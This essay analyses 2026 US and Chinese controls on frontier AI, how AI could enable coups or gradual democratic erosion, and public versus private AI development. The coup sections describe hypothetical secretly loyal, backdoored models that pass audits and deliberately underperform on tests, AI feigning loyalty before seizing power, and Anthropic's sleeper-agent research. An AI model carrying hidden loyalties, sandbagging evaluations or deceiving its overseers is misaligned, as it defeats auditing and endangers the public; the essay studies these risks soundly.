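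That month Trump created the federal AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The commission enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, so its chairman has powers over companies that Clayton lacks. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump said the task force would also consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, Fortune reports.

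The NSA disputes VandeHei's December report of a request to pause encryption research. A pause would have gone further than the earlier interventions, which controlled who could use a finished model, because it would have limited what researchers could study inside the companies.

### Is this licensing?

Critics as politically different as the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute call the American system de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the executive order as creating a de facto preapproval regime.

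Officials can reasonably point out that no law requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model, and that the executive order creates no such duty. A mandatory system would need a law behind it, and Just Security expects courts to quickly block one without it. On this view, OpenAI agreed to a request it could have refused, and the government restricted Anthropic under export law because of a specific danger.

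But for 18 days Anthropic literally needed a license. House members wrote to Lutnick that he had imposed "a license requirement on the public distribution" of a model, in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from the office of Rep. Liccardo. The best evidence for the critics comes from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reports. A review is not very voluntary if the government may restrict the models of companies that skip it.

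The term therefore fits only the few companies that make the most powerful closed models. The framework exempts open models and will probably leave out many companies whose models are less advanced. The term may also overstate how formal the system is, since an ordinary license comes with published standards and often a right of appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

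A clear test would be a lab that skipped the review, released a comparable model and suffered no consequences. OpenAI disliked the delay but chose not to skip the review.

### How China controls its developers

China mostly regulates AI when it reaches the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for people in China and exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is officially registration rather than licensing, but in practice a company cannot launch a public chatbot until the regulator accepts its filing. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

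So both governments avoid the word "license" for something that works much like one. But the American review concentrates on hacking, while much of the Chinese one concerns what a chatbot says. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their services from producing material that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. A technical standard from 2024 set numerical thresholds for these duties. Companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The 5 percent limit stopped companies from passing with a chatbot that avoided every sensitive subject.

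The state also influences companies by investing in them. In January 2025, state-backed investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). State-linked investors also sometimes take tiny stakes that carry special rights, and the access these stakes give may matter more than the money. In 2021, one such investor bought 1 percent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got a seat on the subsidiary's board.

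Controls on people are harder to document. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Neither restriction appeared in a published rule. The government also watches companies that try to leave China. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore.

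Yet Chinese companies have been freer to give away their work than American companies might expect. Moonshot and Alibaba, for example, release advanced open models, and Beijing cannot control the copies.

### The two systems on the four tests

| Test for excessive control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Did a legislature grant the power, and can it withdraw it? | Congress passed the export control law in 2018, but lawyers dispute whether it covers access to AI models. | Regulators rely on laws from a legislature that the Communist Party controls. |
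| Are the rules public? | The executive order is public. The framework and the threshold for covered models are not. | The registration and content rules are public. Travel restrictions and much informal pressure are not. |
| Can someone independent reverse a decision? | Courts can, but they have less to review when a company agrees to a request. | Companies can go to court, but the courts answer to the party. |
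| Does the law limit what the government may do with the AI? | The order calls for conditions on use, but the government has not published them. | A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. |

China's AI rules are more public than one might expect. A Chinese startup can look up how many test questions its chatbot will face, while an American lab may not know whether the rules cover its model. But China's rules exist partly to shield the Communist Party from criticism, so publishing them does little to protect the public from the party.

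The United States does much better at letting people challenge decisions. Anthropic publicly rejected the government's reasoning on the evening it received the directive. It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company doing the same with an order from Beijing. A customer also took the government to court, and members of both parties criticized Kessler's bureau at his hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly took the form of private letters to individual companies. But these checks worked only after the government had acted. Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to.

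Neither country does well on the fourth test. Three days after the executive order, Trump directed national security agencies in a memorandum to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the agencies must follow applicable law when they use AI. Under the review, officials get a powerful model for up to 30 days before its first outside users have it. They might only test the model during that time, but without the framework the public cannot tell whether anything stops them from using it for intelligence work.

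### China, hackers or politics?

The timing of the American controls suggests that hacking was the main cause. Trump's order came about two months after Mythos, and officials restricted GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. Criminals can exploit a weak hospital network as easily as a foreign army can, so the government would have had a reason to act even without a foreign rival.

Rivalry with China supplied part of the legal basis for the June letter, since one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns foreign military intelligence, but it also gave opponents of control their best argument. In July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open model that largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, warning that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework could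 do nothing about Kimi K3, because it relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A delay can still give defenders time to fix their systems, but perhaps only a few weeks.

Domestic politics may explain why the government treated the two American companies differently. Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, got a 90-minute deadline and then a legal order, while OpenAI got a request and a 13-day delay. White House officials told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with it, but they talked a great deal about Anthropic's attitude, which is a poor guide to whether its model is safe. One person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be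 an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

A grudge cannot be the whole explanation, because officials restricted OpenAI too. The cases also had a nonpolitical difference, since Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not. A shortage of experts may also have contributed. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut the staff of the main civilian cybersecurity agency by a third, which would have made a slower, more careful review harder.

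These events support the second step of the argument, that governments will take control, but they weaken its link to the first. Fear of hackers was probably enough to make the government intervene, so control could grow even if the United States and China stopped racing. The third step, secrecy, also happened, though the official who defended keeping the framework private did not mention a foreign threat. The later steps have much less support. The government did not use AI to replace the people it depends on, and it allowed public access to both Fable and GPT-5.6 within weeks.

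Foreign users had the least say in these decisions. They cannot vote in American elections, and the June letter specifically cut off their access. When the controls ended, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

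## How could control of advanced AI become control of a country?

When the American government restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Lutnick had to sign a letter and Anthropic's staff had to switch the models off. Any of them could have refused, though they would have faced consequences. Advanced AI could let a ruler have orders carried out without relying on people who might refuse.

### Why rulers need other people

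On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, but that he had not obeyed. Many of the soldiers moved slowly. Inside, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed the end of martial law partly to the soldiers' half-hearted obedience.

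Officials and workers can defeat a coup even when soldiers support it. In March 1920 a brigade of German troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. Civil servants ignored him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off trains, water and electricity. He gave up after four days. But refusal can also help a coup, as it did here when the regular army would not defend the elected government.

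*Liberty by Design*, an essay on automated government, exaggerates when it claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even if ordered to. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army went in without him and killed at least several hundred people. People are an unreliable check, but a leader planning a coup cannot know who will refuse, and that uncertainty is a deterrent.

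Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how AI could remove that uncertainty. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. Its three risk factors are AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into AI systems during development, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

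An invented example shows how they could work together. Suppose Anna Lorne is prime minister of a democracy that is home to a leading AI company. She has won two elections, expects to lose the third, and does not intend to leave office.

### AI workers loyal to one leader

Lorne starts with the civil service. She promises faster permits and shorter queues, and AI agents deliver both. As tax inspectors, prosecutors' assistants and clerks at the electoral commission retire, agents take over their work. Lorne insists that the agents put her office's directives first and make only a minimal check that an instruction is legal. When she orders an investigation of the opposition's donors, the agent complies, where a human inspector might have refused or called a journalist. Officials can no longer block her orders by refusing to carry them out.

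Then a border crisis gives the prime minister a reason to automate part of the army. The new drones and robots must obey both her and the law, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. If she orders them to surround parliament, they may well do it. Her order doesn't go through a special forces commander who could refuse it, so the soldiers' veto is gone too.

Forethought does not expect military AI to be unconditionally loyal to leaders by default, because legislators and the press would watch closely what a government put into its army. It worries that leaders would push for loyalty anyway, since obedient systems are useful to them long before they think of a coup. A head of state who is also commander in chief even has a legitimate argument for it. One proposed remedy is to design AI to refuse unlawful orders. The main difficulty is specifying when it should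 refuse, because AI that always obeys its commander would join a coup if ordered to, while AI that decides for itself which orders are lawful might refuse a proper order in a war.

Lorne does not need to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

Suppose parliament notices the gap and passes a law requiring the army's AI to put the constitution above the prime minister. Independent auditors will test every system before the army can use it. Lorne now needs help from the head of the AI company, an old friend. AI does most of the company's research and follows the friend's instructions. The friend tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to Lorne, and to have each generation pass that loyalty on to the next. The army's systems then pass every test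 despite their hidden loyalty to Lorne.

A few years earlier he would have had to ask engineers to do this, and one of them might have reported him. Now he can do it without any engineer knowing, and the auditors cannot object because they cannot find it.

Researchers have already built crude versions of such models. In 2024, a team at Anthropic trained one to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In 2025, another Anthropic team gave a model a hidden goal and asked four groups of researchers to find it. Three groups succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

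There is also a theoretical reason to doubt testing from outside. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a model, for example to approve loans, can plant a back door that no feasible number of trial applications would reveal. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model undetected, because the work took many skilled people and the results were easy to spot. It expects AI to make the work easier and the loyalties subtler, but it also expects detection to improve. Lorne's auditors are therefore least likely to find a secret loyalty if their own AI is much weaker than the company's, or if the company won't let them see how it trained its models.

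### The strongest AI for a handful of people

After spies steal a model, Lorne restricts the company's newest system to herself and five others on security grounds. It is better at law, strategy and hacking than anyone she could hire. Yoon needed generals to plan with, and a leader who wants to bend the law usually needs lawyers and pollsters too. Any of them could leak the plan or talk the leader out of it. With the model, Lorne can plan alone, so her advisers lose the chance to stop her.

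Lorne's opponents are also weaker than they look. The opposition still has lawyers and the newspapers still have reporters, but they use last year's AI. Lorne may even be able to hide how far behind they are, because a model secretly loyal to her could deliberately do badly on official tests.

Forethought expects access to the best AI models to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, faster progress or a government merger could leave fewer projects at the frontier. Within each project, fewer people might use the best models, because the models are dangerous and because AI has replaced the researchers who used to need access. A chief executive or head of state might escape these restrictions by demanding an exemption. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a model, if AI by then does as much with a given amount of computation as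 the human brain does.

Lorne might begin with exclusive access, since the model could advise her on how to get loyal machines into the army. That makes the three risk factors more dangerous together than any would be alone. The decisive step could therefore also look responsible. Officials already helped choose the first users of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, for reasons unrelated to a coup.

### A coup or a slow erosion?

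Lorne could now stay in power by staging a coup. On election night, robots could surround parliament and the phone network could fail, and she could announce that foreign hackers had corrupted the count. Amadori and colleagues discuss "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence could subvert every political and military authority.

An elected leader who controls advanced AI could also take over a country gradually, without a coup. Her AI agents could audit all of the opposition's donors and few of her own, and each audit would be lawful. They could find safety violations at the last independent television station, and small errors in the registrations of thousands of voters who usually oppose her. A judge could overturn any of these decisions, but the agents would make hundreds more every day. Elections would still take place, and she would win them. Political scientists call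 this gradual removal of checks from within the system democratic backsliding. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labor would end that shortage.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though coups have become less common. A coup is easy to recognize, so people know when to resist, whereas the gradual erosion of democracy gives them no obvious moment to protest. Erosion also needs neither robots nor superintelligence. A tax agency would need much weaker AI to target donors than an army would need to replace its soldiers. This makes erosion the more likely route to control of a country, at least in the near future.

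It also gives opponents more time. Poland's Law and Justice party took control of the constitutional court and public television after 2015, but still lost its majority in 2023 because voters could remove it. Lorne would have to prevent voters from removing her, and vote counting still involves many people. In July 2024, volunteers in Venezuela collected printed tallies from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, which showed that President Nicolás Maduro had lost. The volunteers could publicize the result but not enforce it, and Maduro began another term because the army and the courts stood by him.

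In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leader wins landslides with perfectly calibrated messages. This is one of the weaker parts of its case. Forethought admits that nobody knows how much better than people AI will be at persuasion and political strategy, and voters who dislike a government may not change their minds, however clever its advertising.

### Can any constitution limit superintelligence?

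The political scientist Daniel Deudney and his student Devanshu Singh raised a more basic problem in *Bounding Power*, a 2024 essay in Isonomia Quarterly. Liberal democracy grew out of a republican tradition that protected the public by limiting despots' power. Katzke and Futerman summarize the essay as arguing that superintelligence would be such a great source of power that no effective limit on it seems credible. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay among works arguing that whoever reached superintelligence first could take over the world.

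A supreme court has no army, so it can stop a president only if the officials, soldiers and citizens who side with it are stronger than those who side with the president. A constitution helps them act together by giving them a shared standard for judging when a leader has gone too far. But if the president's AI is stronger than all of them combined, they could agree that the president has broken the law and still be unable to do anything about it. The best they could then hope for is what Katzke and Futerman call "enlightened despotism", in which the public depends on the ruler's goodwill.

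Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat every foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their own country. An American president who could use it to overpower China could also overpower a state's National Guard. This is a problem for anyone who wants to win the AI race in order to save democracy.

The conclusion depends heavily on the premise that one person or group holds nearly unlimited power. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would provide this kind of military advantage, but do not try to show that it would. If Congress, the courts and the states each had systems about as strong as the president's, they might restrain one another much as they do now. Deudney and Singh do not seem to have given up on constitutions. In *Why Isonomia Quarterly?*, Christensen (2024), the magazine's editor,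 describes their essay as partly about how constitutional republicanism could help solve the problem.

Checks could weaken well before anyone had unlimited power. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost is concerned with AI that holds authority, but a judge would have a similar problem with a ruler whose AI could write a brilliant legal defense of anything, because the judge might not be able to tell a sound argument from a misleading one.

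### What police purchases in China show

Nobody has governed a country with superintelligence, so the best evidence comes from much weaker AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition helped the Chinese authorities keep control. It used a database of world news to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. It also searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

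Security agencies bought more of this AI after local unrest, mostly in the quarter right after it. This alone does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a booming city might have both more protests and a richer police force. To address this, the researchers counted only the unrest that local weather could predict, since a downpour can keep protesters at home but does not change the police budget. They got similar results.

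They used the weather again to test whether the AI reduced unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest where the police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing and not from some general advantage of modern, well-equipped cities.

Police agencies that bought more of the AI also went on to hire fewer staff and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. This is a small example of a government needing fewer people to keep order.

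The companies gained as well. Beraja and colleagues found that two years after winning their first security contract in a place with above-average unrest, firms were producing about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped to pay for better AI, which could make further repression easier.

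The study is good evidence that a government under pressure will buy AI to control its people, and that even narrow AI can help. It is much weaker evidence about Lorne. China was a one-party state before it had facial recognition, so the study cannot show that AI would turn a democracy into a dictatorship. It measures local unrest, which is far less serious than a threat to the regime, and the researchers do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Cameras could identify protesters in these cities, but police officers still had to arrest them and could in principle have refused.

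### Would the technology spread too fast?

If everyone soon has equally good AI, nobody can use it to dominate the rest. Open models could make this happen: Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched its American rivals within weeks. But Forethought argues that developers will probably never release the most dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design, and will share others only after months of internal use. It also argues that once AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability.

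That reply depends on a forecast about acceleration, and events since April 2025 do not clearly support the part about access. A bigger weakness of the objection is that it answers only the worry about exclusive access. If the army's robots obey Lorne, an equally capable chatbot would be little help to the opposition. The opposition would also need chips to run its copies. Forethought notes that sharing a model does less good if a few people control most of the computing power, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on wider access.

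### Would a usurper still need people?

AI systems need robots for physical tasks such as guarding a bridge, and somebody has to build and repair those robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks, but expects military competition to drive that progress. It also argues that AI could design weapons and run factories so quickly that one person might build a private army in secret.

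Some routes don't require robots. In another of the paper's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This could work because coups often succeed by seeming inevitable.

The objection is stronger about what happens after a coup. Kapp had enough troops to take Berlin but could not run Germany without its workers. Forethought answers that a new ruler could replace strikers with AI, but that would require automating power stations, ports and farms as well as a few battalions. There could be years when AI was good enough to seize a capital but a general strike could still bring down the new government.

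### Would the AI obey?

An AI that could take over a country for someone could perhaps take it over for itself. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, separates three fears that people often treat as one: that a company, a government or the AI itself will become the dictator. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed the political dangers.

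Forethought argues that its case holds whether or not people can make AI obey. If they can, they can make it obey one person. If they can't, a leader who didn't realize this might attempt a coup with AI that was only pretending to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the leader. Forethought concedes that a leader would be less likely to use AI that was obviously disobedient.

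This is a good answer for the public, which loses in both cases, but doubt could deter a leader more than it suggests. The head of the AI company told Lorne that the army's robots were loyal to her, but she can't check whether they are actually loyal to him. Relying on them would be the same kind of gamble that Yoon took on his soldiers. The slower route carries less of this risk, because tax audits don't require an AI that could seize power by itself.

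### Could a company leader do the same?

Forethought agrees that people outside government also pose this danger. It considers company executives the people most likely to plant secret loyalties in AI systems, because they control the training and might have no human staff left to object. In one scenario, the government tries to break up a dominant AI company, and the company's chief executive orders its robots to build a swarm of tiny drones and takes over the capital.

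As early as 2017, two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote in an email that they feared control of AGI would let Elon Musk become a dictator if he chose to, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

Lorne already commands the army, appoints officials and can call a restriction on AI a matter of national security, so she may need to break fewer laws than the chief executive to take control. He, however, understands the technology and can change it before anyone else sees it. A government that took over his company would combine these advantages, but it would still need someone to run the project. Forethought imagines such a director, Dr. Nathan Reeves, who fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work and makes the military's AI secretly loyal to himself. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares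 himself head of state.

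## Is power safer with one public project or several private developers?

A chief executive who controls the best AI could threaten a country as much as its prime minister could, so keeping AI out of government hands would not by itself keep power in check. Some people who fear concentrated power therefore want the government to take over AI development, because they would rather it be controlled by someone they can vote out.

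### The case for a public project

Nobody elected the people who run the leading AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders fears that a handful of billionaires will decide the future of humanity "with virtually no democratic input". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that private projects lose legitimacy as AI advances, because one company would make decisions for everyone with little guarantee that it would share the benefits.

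Company boards were built to look after shareholders' interests, not to hold political power. An ordinary board can dismiss a chief executive who loses shareholders' money. OpenAI tried to do better by putting itself under a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity. In November 2023 that board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Employees and an investor had overruled the board, and the public had no say.

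A government agency must also follow rules that don't apply to a company. In the United States, the Constitution forbids the government to punish people for their opinions, and citizens can demand an agency's records. A private developer can refuse to serve its critics and keep its records private.

A single project would also end the race between American labs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. That provision is understandable, since a lab that stops alone loses customers and may not make the world any safer. A single project could set one threshold for stopping development, and no domestic competitor would benefit when it stopped.

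Model weights might also be safer in a single public project. A RAND Corporation report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites supports Aschenbrenner's view that companies may need government help to keep out a determined state. With four labs, each would also have to secure its own weights, and a thief would need to breach only one lab.

### Who can hold each one to account?

Elections give voters only crude control over a technology. Voters choose a president every four years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and they can't punish a secret decision, such as the one to build the atomic bomb. A public project would therefore be accountable only to the extent that it was open, but the people who want one for national security reasons also want it to be secret.

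A company answers to people besides its board. Customers can switch to a competitor, engineers can quit and work for one, and prosecutors can charge its executives. Forethought adds that a government starts with far more hard power than any company on its territory. The government can monitor the company and, if necessary, take it over by force, whereas no higher authority can do this to the government's own project.

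This is a strong argument for private development, but it assumes that the government stays stronger than the company and independent of it. A company that automated its research in secret might grow too powerful before officials noticed. Even if officials did notice, they might not act if they relied on the company's software for their own security, as they do in Hadshar's Apex scenario.

### What would a merger change?

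Forethought compared one Western project with several in December 2024. It found that the benefits of merging were less certain than they look.

Teams inside a single project could still race each other, and regulation could slow down competing companies without merging them. Competition also helps by giving companies a reason to look for faults in one another's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

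Merging the American developers into one public project could either ease or intensify the race with China. A merger would pool chips now divided among the companies, which might lengthen the American lead. With a longer lead, the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI was about to surpass people. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. It might also blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

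A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings for a spy to exploit than the separate labs had. Forethought therefore expects a merger to improve security more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the means and motive to keep trying. If pooling chips sped up the work, the project would also have less time to build its defenses before reaching dangerous capabilities.

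Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, and it describes three ways this would happen.

The most obvious risk of a single public project is that it would have no rivals. If engineers at one lab noticed that another lab's model gave slightly worse legal advice to critics of the government, they would understand what they had found, and their employer could win customers by publishing it. If the labs merged, both groups of engineers would work for the same employer, which would no longer have that incentive to publish.

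Outsiders would also have less access to advanced AI. With no competitors to outsell, the project could keep its best models to itself, and everyone else would fall further behind.

Finally, a single public project and the state would become less independent of each other. The president could give one project much more attention than each of several companies, and the project would gain access to the state's other resources.

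Forethought's best guess is that merging the developers into one project would probably do more harm than good, because of the danger of concentrated power. It calls this very uncertain and says it could be wrong if only a single project could guard its weights well enough, if regulation failed to restrain competing labs, if China did not speed up in response to a merger, or if someone designed a single project with limits that worked.

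The conclusion also depends on how one weighs tyranny against other disasters. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent might accept a lot of concentrated power to reduce that risk modestly. Forethought also thinks the number of projects matters less than how well they are run, so a single accountable project could be safer than four badly regulated companies. I find this the most useful part of its analysis.

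### A made-up example with four projects

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when rivals lower the chance of an unexposed attempt to grab power. Suppose each project has a 2 percent chance of attempting a power grab, and each rival independently exposes an attempt with probability *q*. A single project has no rivals, so the chance of an unexposed attempt is 2 percent.

With four projects there are four chances that somebody tries, but anyone who tries has to get past three rivals. All three miss the attempt with probability (1 − *q*)³. The chance of at least one unexposed attempt is therefore:

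1 − [1 − 0.02(1 − *q*)³]⁴

If *q* is 0.3, this comes to about 2.7 percent, which is higher than the risk from a single project. If *q* is 0.5, it is about 1.0 percent, half the single project's risk. Four projects become safer than one when *q* is above roughly 0.37. Two projects become safer than one only when *q* is above about 0.5, because each has only one rival watching it.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because a government secrecy order could silence all three rivals at once, or all three might check for hidden loyalties with the same faulty tool. The last column of the table is based on a 20 percent chance of a shared failure like these.

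| Chance that each rival exposes an attempt (*q*) | One project | Four projects, independent rivals | Four projects, 20% chance that all rivals fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Four projects are more dangerous than one if all the rivals fail together more than about a quarter of the time, however alert they are otherwise. A president could also draw all four companies into the same plot. No rival would then be left to expose it, and four companies would be no safer than one.

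The example makes the single project look too risky by leaving out the inspectors, legislators and whistleblowers who might expose an attempt. But it may also understate the risk of an attempt, since the head of the only project would have more to gain. If that raised the chance of an attempt there to 4 percent, four projects would be safer once *q* passed about 0.2. Exposing a power grab also does not stop it unless somebody can act on the news.

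Nobody knows the value of *q*. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Fable in June 2026, so companies do examine one another's products. But Fable was on sale, whereas a power grab would probably rely on a model that no rival had seen. The American review system also gives officials influence over all the leading developers at once, which makes the developers' checks on one another more likely to fail together.

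### The 2026 fight over ownership

On June 18, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. The companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would vote those shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. At the companies' valuations then, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000.

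Sanders also wants the government to have as many seats on each board as the other owners. The commission could then block a decision, but it could not force one through if the other owners united against it. The companies would stay separate, which would avoid some of the dangers of a merger, but the same seven people would hold half of each competing company. They would gain little when one company beat another, so they might slow the domestic race. They could also tell every company to keep quiet about the same thing.

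Some of the bill's critics share its aims. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders (a data scientist, not the senator) and Bruce Schneier (2026) warn that a government that profits from AI companies will protect them, for example by removing regulations and promoting chip sales. They note that Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener. They would rather tax the industry and build a public model to compete with it, as Swiss universities did with Apertus. This would add a public developer while keeping the private ones. But they admit that Apertus does not seriously compete with the best private models, so its makers would struggle to spot misuse of a much stronger model.

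Two months later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed that if the two companies failed financially, the government should turn their research teams into national labs overseen by Congress and have local or regional utilities run the data centers. The labs would work on making AI more useful and stop trying to replace people with AGI. That would remove much of the danger of a public project, but a government that took over the labs to win a race would be unlikely to agree to it.

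Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for using the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without paying for them, as a matter of sovereignty. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier piece in his newsletter, Forever Wars, acknowledges legal obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills, and in 1953 Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. The piece therefore suggests waiting for an AI bubble to burst and then imposing contracts that fall just short of confiscation. It also suggests adding justices to the Supreme Court, or threatening to, so that the court abandons the 1952 ruling.

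That would remove one of the main legal limits on a president's power to seize private property, and later presidents might not share Ackerman's politics. The threat is plausible. In early 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Altman said at the time that nationalization did not seem very likely on the current trajectory.

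Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from further left that ownership is the wrong issue. It argues that AI is designed to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that nationalizing it would not change this. The argument also applies to political power, because an automated tax office has no clerks who might refuse an order, whether a company or the state owns the software.

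Free-market critics object that public ownership would make AI political. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. Thierer expects AI companies to spend their effort on pleasing officials, and officials to exert influence over what models may output. He quotes David Sacks, who warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion we’re already sliding toward". Sacks fears a central government AI with even more power over information and behavior.

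Thierer's worry about speech is the strongest part of this case, because a state that owned people's main source of answers could shape what they believed. But one of his own examples suggests that private ownership is a limited safeguard. He describes how Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. Those broadcasters were private companies, and ordinary regulation gave Carr enough power to threaten them. Thierer would rely on broad taxes and general regulation, but that leaves open what would restrain a company that pulled far ahead of its competitors.

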